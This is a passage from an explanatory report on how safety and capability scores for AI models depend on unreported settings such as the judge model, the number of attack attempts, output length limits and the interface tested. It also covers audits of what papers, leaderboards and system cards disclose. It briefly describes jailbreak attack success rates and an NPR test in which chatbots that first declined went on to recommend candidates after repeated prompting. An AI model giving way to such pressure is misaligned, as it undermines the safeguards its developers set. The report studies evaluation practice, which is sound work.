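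On the refusal test, Gringras found a kappa of 0.35 between the keyword classifier and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 94.7% of 3,451 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.86. GPT-5.2 regraded about 50 replies from the same test, with a kappa of 0.49 against the original grades. That sample was small and favoured long replies, so this kappa may not reflect GPT-5.2's agreement on typical replies.

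If two judges disagree on a share d of the replies, their overall scores can differ by at most d, and will differ by less if some of the disagreements cancel out. For Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.6, the limit is 5.3 points on this sample, though it could be higher for any one model's replies. Switching between these two judges could explain a 2-point gap on this sample, but not a 20-point gap.

### The largest source of variance on AILuminate

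Messing compared the choice of judge with other grading settings. He took 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate and collected replies from Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. After dropping three refusals, he had 141 items, each a prompt and one reply. Three judge models graded the items under several wordings of the grading instructions, at different temperatures and in repeated calls.

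| Source of variance in the average safety score | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge and item together | 16.7% |
| Judge and wording of the instructions together | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions alone | under 0.5% |

The top row reflects differences in how strict the judges are overall. The "judge and item" row reflects their remaining disagreements about particular replies. The three rows that involve the judge add up to 73%. To check whether one unusual judge was responsible, Messing removed each judge in turn, and the total stayed between 68% and 83%.

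On this evidence, a report on a judged safety test most needs to name the judge. The wording of the judge's instructions had almost no effect on average, but it affected some judges differently from others, which accounts for the 12.4%. A report that names the judge but not its instructions therefore omits a detail that can change the score.

Three judges are too few to estimate how much judges in general differ, and 36 prompts cover little of what a safety test might include. Because the replies were fixed before grading began, the figures cover the judge's instructions and temperature, not the prompt or temperature used with the tested models. They are shares of a total, not points on the safety score. They also do not describe AILuminate's official scores. MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark and helped fund the study, used an ensemble of judges in version 1.0 and has used its own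 trained evaluator since version 1.2.

A strict judge lowers every model's score, so much of the judge effect cancels when one judge grades all the models in a comparison. The effect remains when the scores come from reports that used different judges, or when someone compares a single score with a threshold. Messing's equation has no term for a judge that favours a particular model, so his results cannot show how often changing the judge would reorder the models.

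Ignoring the judge also makes a score look too precise. In Messing's safety example and a second one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the true uncertainty was about two to three times what a reader would have assumed. He estimates that grading the 141 items with three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeated calls would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

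### Number of attempts and output length

Some safety tests measure how often deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed. This attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the evaluator allows for each harmful request, because one successful attempt is enough, as in pass@k. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the rate is 2% with one attempt and 64% with 50. In practice, the rate rises more slowly because some requests are harder than others. Even so, an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

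*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and found no single multidimensional safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently across leading models. Organizations differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts, the judge and the way they report results. In their synthesis, Ulurmak and Kurban did not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence if the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

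HarmBench, a benchmark released in 2024 to standardize attack testing, found that the maximum output length could change attack success rates by up to 30%, so it fixed this setting. Earlier papers had used different lengths, which made their results hard to compare. A short limit can end a reply before it reaches any harmful content, and a judge may then mark the fragment as safe.

Length limits can also affect some current models more than others. Gringras had planned to allow 2,048 tokens in scaffolded runs, but a configuration error set the limit to 1,024. He excluded 625 empty replies, 519 of which had hit the limit. On the refusal test, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged final calls used at least 1,000 tokens, compared with under 2% of GPT-5.2's. A limit of about 1,000 tokens would therefore cut off Gemini's replies far more often than GPT-5.2's.

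### A dispute over voting answers

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of seven AI products. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. The researchers used the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions as their questions. About one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with about one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

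McQue (2026) reported the findings for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the replies in that story. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had checked internally and found responses from the developer interface and the web comparable.

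Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle, because a consumer app combines a model with default instructions and other features that a developer doesn't automatically get. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its handling of requests for voting advice. But that update concerned advice about how to vote, so it may not have affected errors about registration deadlines.

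If the nonprofit's comparison was sound, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate. Readers can't judge this from the announcement, which names the seven products but not the interface, the model snapshots or whether the models could search the web. Asking Claude about 100 questions through each interface would be enough to detect a difference if its error rate were 33% through one and 10% through the other.

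The error rates also depend on how the researchers counted refusals. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish "answers" to voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If the accuracy figures also count these as answers, a product could lower its error rate by declining more questions. For example, a chatbot that responds to 70 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 10% if refusals count as answers and 14% if they don't.

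For ordinary voters, the web version is the more relevant one to test. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood.

NPR ran its own test of whether five chatbots would recommend candidates, and the result depended on the number of prompts. According to Bot Mutiny, all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, some of which said that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to both a liberal and a conservative test user. An evaluator who had stopped at the first reply would have recorded no recommendations. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to draw out a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's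 *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample week. That estimate is compatible with NPR's finding, which concerns what the chatbots do when a user persists.

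## What research papers leave out

Academic papers often omit evaluation settings, as the announcement of the voting test did, and several research groups have audited papers to count the omissions. In 2024, Balloccu and colleagues examined 255 studies of ChatGPT for signs of data contamination and poor evaluation practice. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, Balloccu's group found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in a single year. Newer audits record which settings each paper states.

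### How an audit works

An auditor chooses a sample of papers, lists the settings to look for, and writes a rule for when a paper has disclosed each one. The disclosure rate for a setting is then

disclosure rate = papers that disclose the setting / papers to which the setting applies

Four recent audits made these choices very differently. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and used a language model to extract the settings. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers on pipelines, systems that chain steps such as searching documents, calling tools and writing an answer. *Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 672 benchmarks for programming tasks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi,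 2026) scored the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight of which test agents.

Many papers describe a setting incompletely, so the measured disclosure rate can depend on how these papers are counted. Pattnayak and Bhatia looked more closely at 20 of the papers in their sample. Four fully described the evaluation protocol (the metrics and how scores are combined), and the other 16 described part of it. The disclosure rate is 20% if only full descriptions count and 100% if partial ones count too.

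Disclosure scores also depend on whether fields that don't apply to a paper are counted. Moghadasi and Ghaderi score each field 1 for disclosed, 0.5 for partial and 0 for absent, then average the fields that apply. They gave the paper that introduced SWE-bench, the original set of software problems, a 0 for its scaffold and environment, although it prompts models directly and has no agent scaffold to describe. They accept that another auditor could reasonably have chosen "not applicable", which would raise the paper's average from 0.20 to 0.25. Pattnayak and Bhatia's rubric has no "not applicable" option. They found a full description of the document collection in 75% of papers on document-search systems but only 18% of papers on agents, some of which may have had no collection to describe.

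Two people can check that a rule gives consistent results by applying it separately and comparing their answers. Cao and colleagues did this for all 672 benchmarks and report a Cohen's kappa between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the item. Pattnayak and Bhatia report an average of 0.78 for the 20 papers in their closer look. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores come from one auditor who reviewed each paper once, and they estimate that a second auditor could move two or three scores in either direction.

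### The case of "greedy decoding"

Suppose a paper says only "we use greedy decoding" about its decoding settings, meaning that it ran the model at zero temperature. The reader knows that the model's answers involved no random draws, but not the maximum output length, the number of attempts or the software used. Each audit would treat this sentence differently.

| Audit | Rule | Result for the sentence |
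|---|---|---|
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Full disclosure requires the sampling method and the number of attempts per task | Partial |
| Pattnayak and Bhatia | Randomness controls include seeds, number of runs or sampling strategy, but a single run without a seed counts as missing | Present or missing, depending on which part of the rule the coder applies |
| Cao and colleagues | The paper either records the temperature or doesn't | Recorded, if the coder reads "greedy" as zero temperature |
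| Gringras and Salahshoor | Temperature is not among the six settings in their test of full disclosure | No effect |

Even one auditor can find such a rule hard to apply consistently. The SWE-bench paper states that it used greedy decoding and generated a single solution per problem, which meets Moghadasi and Ghaderi's written threshold. They still gave it 0.5 because it doesn't name the software that ran its downloadable model. The AgentBench paper, which tests agents in eight environments, omits the same detail. It got 1.0 for stating a temperature of zero and reporting one pass per task, a score Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe as borderline. Swapping the two scores would lower AgentBench's average from 0.70 to 0.60 and raise SWE-bench's from 0.20 to 0.30.

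Some omissions in this example matter more than others. Leaving out the seed hardly matters when the software makes no random draws, but leaving out the length limit can matter a great deal, as the spoiled Gemini 3.1 Pro run on GPQA Diamond showed.

### How many papers state every setting

Gringras and Salahshoor started with 112,303 search results, almost all dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and kept 18,574 papers that tested named models. They obtained machine-readable full text for 4,766 of these and checked it for six settings: prompting strategy, reasoning mode (whether extra thinking was on or off), reasoning effort, tool use, scaffolding, and the use of several agents together. They counted a setting only if it applied to the model and to how it was used in the study, so a paper on a 2023 model without a reasoning mode was not marked down for leaving that setting out.

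Prompting strategy had the highest disclosure rate, at 71.9%, and tool use had the lowest, at 5.6%. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) stated whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied to them. That share rose from 0.60% for papers from 2023 to 0.95% for 2024, 1.20% for 2025 and 3.00% for early 2026. Coding papers had the highest share, at 2.42%, while none of the 705 education papers disclosed every applicable setting.

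The rise over time is encouraging, but there were 36 passes in total, so each year's figure depends on a few papers. An easier test cannot explain the rise, because newer models have more settings to report.

The study's headline figure is that 2.2% of abstracts state the reasoning mode, but abstracts have little room for settings. The full-text rate is nearly ten times as high and better reflects what a careful reader can find.

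The 1.18% figure adds little to the individual rates, though it sounds worse. If papers disclosed prompting strategy, reasoning mode and tool use independently, the chance of finding all three in a paper would be 0.719 × 0.212 × 0.056, or 0.9%. That product is so small mainly because few papers mention tool use, and this omission is often harmless. A researcher who sends questions through a developer interface without giving the model any tools has none to describe, and most readers would correctly assume that none were used. The omission is more of a problem when the researcher used a consumer app, which may have searched the web without being asked.

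Gringras and Salahshoor also left 1,710 papers out of the all-settings test because they could not match each paper's main model to a list of that model's features. If those papers were counted and none disclosed every setting, the rate would fall to 0.76%.

Errors by the language model that read the papers could have made the figure too high or too low. Two people checked its output on other items, such as a paper's field and the wording of its conclusions, but the published agreement figures do not cover the six settings. If the model independently missed a fifth of the disclosures for each of three settings, it would recognize only 51% (0.8³) of the papers that disclosed all three. A true rate of 2.3%, which is still low, would then appear as 1.18%.

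The audit's coverage is a more serious limit. About half of the full-text papers are in medicine, so the results describe doctors who test chatbots better than they describe specialists in AI evaluation. "Prompting strategy" can mean a short description such as "zero-shot", without the prompt itself. Gringras and Salahshoor did not track judge models, so even the 36 papers that passed may omit the judge model, the setting with the largest effect in Messing's analysis of AILuminate.

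### Guessing the model and the date

Some papers don't identify the model precisely. In 1,897 of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor analysed, the title and abstract give the main model only as "ChatGPT". They had usable full text for 563 of these papers, and only 189 of those named an identifiable OpenAI model.

For those 189 papers, a reader's guess about the model version can be checked against the full text. Gringras and Salahshoor initially assumed that "ChatGPT" meant the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model named in the full text was more capable than that in 119 cases and equally capable in 70. They also guessed from the test date, assigning GPT-4o to tests run after its release in May 2024. Of 75 such papers, 46 had used an older model. Both guesses are reasonable, but each was wrong more than 60% of the time. Papers that never name a version may differ from these, but nobody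 can check them in the same way.

Only 877 of 4,757 papers (18.4%) gave the date of the test. The rate was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding, with no clear trend over the years. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore estimated many of the test dates they used elsewhere in their analysis, usually as 180 days before publication.

Leading medical journals do much better. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2025 audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers from the top tenth of medical journals, published between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version and 50.9% gave the date of the queries. Gringras and Salahshoor's own sample included journals of all levels, which probably explains much of the difference. Even in the leading journals, only 49.1% of papers gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access.

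### Prompts, temperature and repeated runs

Records are incomplete even for code benchmarks, whose creators usually publish software along with the paper. Cao and colleagues found prompts for 61.8% of them and a temperature for 50.5%. Only 33.4% of the evaluations included repeated runs, and 16.7% of the benchmarks came with full logs of their results.

New benchmark papers were more likely to publish their prompts in 2025 than in 2024, with the share rising from 69% to 74%. Cao and colleagues emphasize that the number of benchmarks without published prompts rose from 64 to 82. The number with published prompts rose faster, from 140 to 233.

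The review goes back to 2014, before modern language models, and 87 of its 672 benchmarks had not been tested on any such model, so they had no temperature to report. If the 49.5% without a temperature is a share of all 672, and none of those 87 recorded one, then about 42% of the other 585 omitted it.

Only 24.6% of the papers named the hardware the researchers used, and only 6.3% named the operating system. The researcher's operating system doesn't affect a commercial model's replies, because the model runs on the provider's machines, but it can affect the score if the harness runs code the model wrote to see whether it passes tests. Hardware matters more for downloadable models. Yuan and colleagues showed that these models' answers can change with the type of graphics processor.

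These gaps reflect researchers' views about what matters as well as lack of effort. Cao and colleagues surveyed 49 researchers who had published at least one paper, and more than 40% considered it unimportant to record and publish the hardware and software used in an experiment.

Papers on pipelines also include little information about randomness. Pattnayak and Bhatia found no randomness controls in 75% of the papers they reviewed. Researchers can't always report a seed, since many commercial providers don't let users set one. But they can report how many times they ran the test, which is often more useful to a reader.

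### What is missing from agent runs

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not decide which score to cite. One report used the official scaffold and the other a custom one. The official scaffold's developers had also changed its version labels in the meantime, so it was hard to tell which version had produced the score.

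Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited eight agent benchmark papers, and none fully specified the scaffold and environment. The usual gap was the container image, a packaged copy of the software in which the agent works. Moghadasi and Ghaderi require a digest, a code computed from the image's contents that changes whenever the contents do. Several papers or their code repositories gave only a tag, a label that the maintainers can later attach to a different image. Requiring a digest is a demanding standard, and an outsider with only a tag may well get the right environment, but cannot be certain.

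None of the eight papers reported the tokens, money or time used to run the models. AgentBench gave an approximate number of calls, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted the information as absent. Without it, a reader may not be able to tell whether a score came from one attempt or from the best of many.

Agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the four papers on older benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval, a coding test. The difference comes from cost and other fields, not from the extra field for scaffold and environment, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest lowers the agent average. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on that field, so removing it would lower their overall average to 0.36.

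The agent scores may be somewhat too low. The web versions of two papers failed to load properly, so the auditor scored them only from their abstracts and code repositories. All twelve papers also introduce benchmarks, and later papers that report new results on those benchmarks may describe their scaffolds in more detail.

Pattnayak and Bhatia found no execution traces in 61% of the 55 papers. An execution trace records the intermediate steps of an agent or pipeline, such as the documents it found and the tools it called. With a trace, a reader can see whether an agent failed because it reasoned badly or because a tool broke. Traces can also reveal faults in the test itself, such as the missing answer options that Gringras found.

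They also tried to reconstruct the evaluation setup of 20 papers from the text and appendices alone. They report that this worked for two, but their breakdown lists no paper that fully specified the base model, the decoding settings or the prompts. Their stated rule requires all of these, so the number should be zero. The exercise excluded code repositories, where many researchers put such details, so an outsider who also read the code could often reconstruct more.

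### Where the audits agree

The table compares the highest and lowest disclosure rates from each audit.

| Audit | Sample | Settings checked | Most often disclosed | Least often disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 4,766 full-text papers, about half in medicine | Six settings and the test date | Prompting strategy, 71.9% | Tool use, 5.6% |
| Ko and colleagues | 159 papers in leading medical journals | A medical reporting checklist | Model version, 96.9% | Web access, 6.3% |
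| Pattnayak and Bhatia | 55 pipeline papers | Eight items needed to repeat an evaluation | Prompts, 64% to 72% by main pipeline type | Randomness controls, 12% to 17% |
| Cao and colleagues | 672 code benchmarks | Prompts, temperature, repeats, hardware and others | Prompts, 61.8% | Operating system, 6.3% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 benchmark papers | Five fields | Benchmark identity, average score 0.71 | Cost, average score 0.17 |

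Researchers usually report something about the prompt but much less about the conditions of the run. Reporting of tool use and web access was almost equally rare in two separate samples, and auditors found little information about randomness wherever they looked for it. These patterns are more reliable than any single percentage because they appear under different rules and in different fields.

Averaging the percentages would not give a meaningful overall rate. Even the figures for prompts measure different things. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for a description of the strategy, Pattnayak and Bhatia for a full template, and Ko and colleagues for the exact wording. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures are average scores, in which two partial disclosures count as much as one full one. The samples also overlap, since SWE-bench and HumanEval appear in both the code review and the twelve-paper audit.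 An average weighted by sample size would mostly reflect Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, which supplies about 84% of the papers in the table.

The audits provide strong evidence that research papers omit settings, but weaker evidence about the settings that matter most for safety tests. None specifically sampled papers that test safety. Only Pattnayak and Bhatia measured how often papers describe the judge, and they found no judge configuration in 27% of papers and no evaluation prompts or criteria in 37%. Under their rubric, a paper that names its judge without giving the parameters counts as partial, so the 27% should be papers that name no judge, some of which may not have used one.

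## What model reports and leaderboards leave out

Many readers get their scores from developers and leaderboards rather than research papers. Developers publish model reports when they release a model, and usually call safety-focused reports "system cards". A leaderboard's operator may run the tests or copy scores from elsewhere, and copied scores can be missing the settings used to produce them.

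### The Evaluation Cards audit

Evaluation Cards, the project in which Reuel and colleagues found gaps in 96.5% of public results, draws on both kinds of source. On 4 June 2026, its database held 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

Only 1,763 combinations reported every required setting, although most tests require just a temperature and a maximum output length. Maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and temperature from 93.9%. Every agent test lacked the plan and limits that the project also requires for agents.

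On the site's non-specialist version, the same flag reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." But the check doesn't cover prompts. A record with the full prompt but no temperature would get this warning, while one with a temperature and a length limit but no prompt would not.

Reuel and colleagues also compared records for 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and a third party had reported results. None of the developers' records included the temperature or the output length. The third-party records included 16.6% of these fields on average.

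### What an empty field means

A setting that is missing from the database may still appear in the original report. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, extracts its records from papers, model reports and leaderboards. Some results come through converters that read the output files of common harnesses, which usually log their settings automatically. Others come from leaderboards, which may list only a name and a number. If outsiders' results come more often through converters and developers' results more often from leaderboards, that could explain much of the difference between 16.6% and 0.0%.

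A rate of exactly zero also looks too low for what developers publish. Liquid AI states the temperature for its GPQA Diamond runs, and Hochlehnert's group listed published temperatures and length limits for 21 downloadable reasoning models. The 180 pairs may not include any of those models, but the developers of the models they do include would have to be unusually secretive to disclose nothing.

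One of the sample records that Reuel and colleagues print covers GPT-4o on a set of tests run with Stanford's HELM library. It lists the harness version and the provider as "unknown" and gives no temperature or length limit. Stanford published all the raw prompts and predictions for its MMLU leaderboard, so a reader might well find the missing details for this result at the source.

The size of this error is unknown. Reuel and colleagues checked by hand whether the software had matched names correctly, but that check doesn't show whether a blank setting is also missing from the source. An auditor could estimate the error by reading the original reports for a random sample of flagged results. If a fifth of the sampled results had every required setting in their original reports, the estimated share of results with missing settings would fall from 96.5% to about 77%.

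An empty field doesn't show why a setting is missing. The developer may have left it out on purpose, forgotten it, or published it in an appendix that the software didn't read. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, a guide for new users, nevertheless describes every undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made". Whatever the reasons for the gaps, the 96.5% figure describes what someone who relies on the combined record can see.

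The audit's figure for benchmark documentation has a similar weakness. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the expected information, or 3 of 28 fields. Most of the 28 fields are filled from descriptions that another tool generates from each benchmark's paper and data files, and that tool had covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a generated description were 93% complete and the others 11%. Since two thirds of all benchmarks have no generated description, the median falls in that group. It therefore mostly reflects the tool's coverage, and a benchmark with only 3 fields filled may be thoroughly documented in its own paper.

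### How the rate fell to 78%

The project's home page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, has since reported that 78% of combinations leave out at least one setting, a much lower rate. The page is undated, but its total has grown to 134,652 combinations. The coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide on the same site, still says that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation, which matches the June figure.

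The definition of a gap changed along with the data. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items: decoding, reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. Some apply only to certain runs. For example, a test scored by option probabilities no longer needs a temperature or length limit, because the model writes no answer. The table applies the old and new definitions to three invented records, none of which mentions reasoning or an agent.

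| Record | June 2026 rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by option probabilities. Gives harness, version and test set, but no temperature or length limit | Gap | No gap |
| Written answers. Gives temperature and length limit, but no harness version | No gap | Gap |
| Written answers. Gives top-p, length limit, harness, version and test set, but no temperature | Gap | No gap |

The later rule is stricter about the harness and more lenient about decoding, where any one of temperature, top-p or top-k is enough. It requires a reasoning budget only if something in the record indicates that the model reasoned, so a record that never mentions reasoning meets the requirement even if the model did reason. This setting can make a substantial difference, as OpenAI's o3-mini scored almost 10 points higher on GPQA at high effort than at low effort.

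The fall from 96.5% to 78% is therefore poor evidence that reporting improved. About 29,600 combinations now have no gap, compared with 1,763 in June. If the rule and the June records had stayed the same, a third of the roughly 84,000 new combinations would need to have no gap, compared with 3.5% of the old ones. That could happen if the project had added large batches of well-logged third-party runs. The new rule could also have reclassified many of the old records as having no gap. Applying both rules to the same snapshot of the database would show how much of the fall came from the rule change.

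One finding survived the change. Output length and decoding were still the items most often missing, from 77% and 76% of combinations.

Neither rule requires disclosure of the judge model, even for safety results, although the judge was the largest source of variance when Messing analysed AILuminate. The later rule does better on the prompt template and answer extraction, though only indirectly. The exact version of a harness often determines both, so an outsider can look them up in the code.

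### When two organizations report the same test

A reader who doubts a score could look for one reported by someone else, but in June 2026 only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the software matched benchmark names correctly in only 77.4% of a sample of 200. If it files one benchmark under two names, two reports on that benchmark look like single reports on different benchmarks.

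Independent results were more common for safety benchmarks than for others. The developer was the only source of results for 0.8% of pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones. But a developer's private safety tests can't have independent results, and a database of public benchmarks probably misses many of these tests.

Organizations that reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark often published different scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 sets of such scores, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points for a percentage. They also report the disagreement as 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with scores from more than one organization, or about 65 out of 900. That total probably includes many pairs for which the organizations had no metric in common, so their scores couldn't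 be compared. The project's home page now gives 21%.

Some of these disagreements are due to chance. If two organizations each run the same model once, and each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. When Yuan's group ran an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on different hardware, s was 4.6 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24 and 1.6 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. If scores follow a bell curve, two such runs would differ by more than the fixed threshold of 5 points about 44% of the time on AIME'24 and about 3% of the time on MATH500.

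Other gaps between reported scores may come from testing different models. The database files GPT-4o's dated snapshots under one model name and keeps the date as a separate label. In OpenAI's own table, three of those snapshots have GPQA scores from 46.0% to 53.1%, so two organizations that correctly tested different snapshots could report scores that differ by more than the threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the audit lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2". That name covers several models, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, which would explain a 41-point gap better than any difference in prompts would.

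A few disagreements are too large to be due to chance and are harder to explain. Three organizations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. With 500 problems, chance would rarely account for more than a few points of that gap. The lowest figure came from LLM Stats, which collects scores from other sources, so a reader would first have to find out who ran the test.

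The threshold can also exclude differences that matter, especially in safety. If one organization reports 98% safe replies and another reports 94%, the gap is under 5 points, but the second organization's failure rate is three times as high (6% versus 2%).

The 181 groups are also fewer than 1% of all combinations, and they aren't a random sample, because organizations tend to repeat popular tests on popular models. Large disagreements are common in this small set, but the 51.9% rate can't be applied to scores that only one party has reported.

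### Three releases read by hand

Reading the original documents avoids the problem of lost fields. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in one-page summaries for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. They looked for the metric and prompting method for each score, as well as safety results.

| Model | Metric | Prompting method | Safety results |
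|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B, instruction-tuned) | Found for every score except the safety average, often by checking other papers | Found, but different for almost every benchmark | One average over six datasets |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Missing for 5 of 11 benchmarks | Missing for many scores | None |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | Missing for all 13 benchmarks | Missing for all 13 | None |

Some of these gaps are small. A reader who sees 62.1% for GPQA Diamond can safely assume it is the share of correct answers. The missing prompting method is more serious, since the model could have been given anything from a plain question to a set of solved examples. Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, which has not yet been trained to refuse requests. A refusal test would therefore reveal little about it, but a bias test would still have been useful.

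OLMo 2 had the best documentation of the three, but its only safety score was an average of 80.6%. Five datasets at 95% and one at 8.6% would give the same average as six datasets at 80.6%. Dhar and colleagues could not tell from the average how the model did on toxicity or bias.

For Gemini Flash 2.0, Dhar and colleagues relied on Google's developer documentation and a blog post from December 2024. The blog post mentions a review by an internal safety committee but gives no findings. Google may have published more elsewhere or later, as Alibaba did when it followed the Qwen3 blog post with a technical report. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that three models are too few to support a claim about developers in general. The cases are more useful as evidence of how much effort it takes to find evaluation settings. Even for OLMo 2, which comes from a project that aims to be open, they had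 to piece the settings together from the main paper, its appendix, cited papers and benchmark websites.

### Twenty evaluation reports

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) hand-scored a larger set of 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025. Developers wrote 13 of them, and outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute wrote the other seven. Each report was scored 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine items, with 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The overall average was 0.86.

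All 20 reports scored at least 1 for describing how the evaluators ran their tests, but only three scored 2. Information about access and resources, which covers computing power, time, and whether the evaluators tested the model with its safeguards on, was much rarer. Thirteen reports gave none, and no report got full marks. Only three of the 20 disclosed anything about how the evaluators were selected or paid, and those mostly described the people hired for human comparison scores.

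Developers' reports scored about the same as outsiders' on test procedures, with an average of 1.15 across 13 developers' reports and 1.14 across the seven others. This is another reason to doubt that developers disclose as little as the 0.0% in the Evaluation Cards audit suggests. The comparison is rough because the scale has only three steps, and a report can score 1 for a general description that includes neither a temperature nor a length limit.

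Reports from the same company also varied, so one document is a poor guide to a company's reporting habits. Google DeepMind's four documents averaged from 0.56 to 1.44. The 1.44 was the highest score of all 20 documents, and the lowest was 0.22, for reports from Mistral and DeepSeek.

### The safety parts of system cards

Outsiders have paid particular attention to how developers report tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes what system cards disclose about these tests. For the biology tests in one Anthropic card, it lists the software environment, tools, agent harness, use of extended thinking, and comparison scores from people and other AI systems. It also lists the use of "helpful-only" variants, versions of a model without the usual training to refuse.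 An evaluator who tests only the normal version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

According to the same entry, Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version of the model. This removes the doubt about development checkpoints, at least for those tests. The entry lists the kinds of detail reported but not their values, so the card may or may not give every setting needed to repeat the tests.

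*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed for such evaluations. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available, and each included useful details that the other two lacked. This suggests that many of the omissions were choices, since a company would need a special reason to withhold a detail about its biology tests that a rival could publish. Because the study picked unusually thorough reports, it is weak evidence of how much a typical report leaves out.

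System cards can also change after publication, so a count of omissions depends on when an auditor reads the card. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on 9 September. According to the change log, the revision expanded the discussion of limitations and clarified which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training the model and how one test related to the training. An auditor who read the card before the revision could have marked these details as missing or unclear. The change log is a useful disclosure because it lets readers see that the text they cite may have changed.

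For some models, stating the safeguards is as important as stating the snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model released in two forms. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Tests of how often "Claude 5.1" complies with dangerous requests could therefore produce two quite different but correct results, depending on which form was tested.

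OpenAI's safeguards also have several layers, including the model's own refusals and separate programs that check conversations for abuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, so readers can tell that the figure is about the model more than the whole system.

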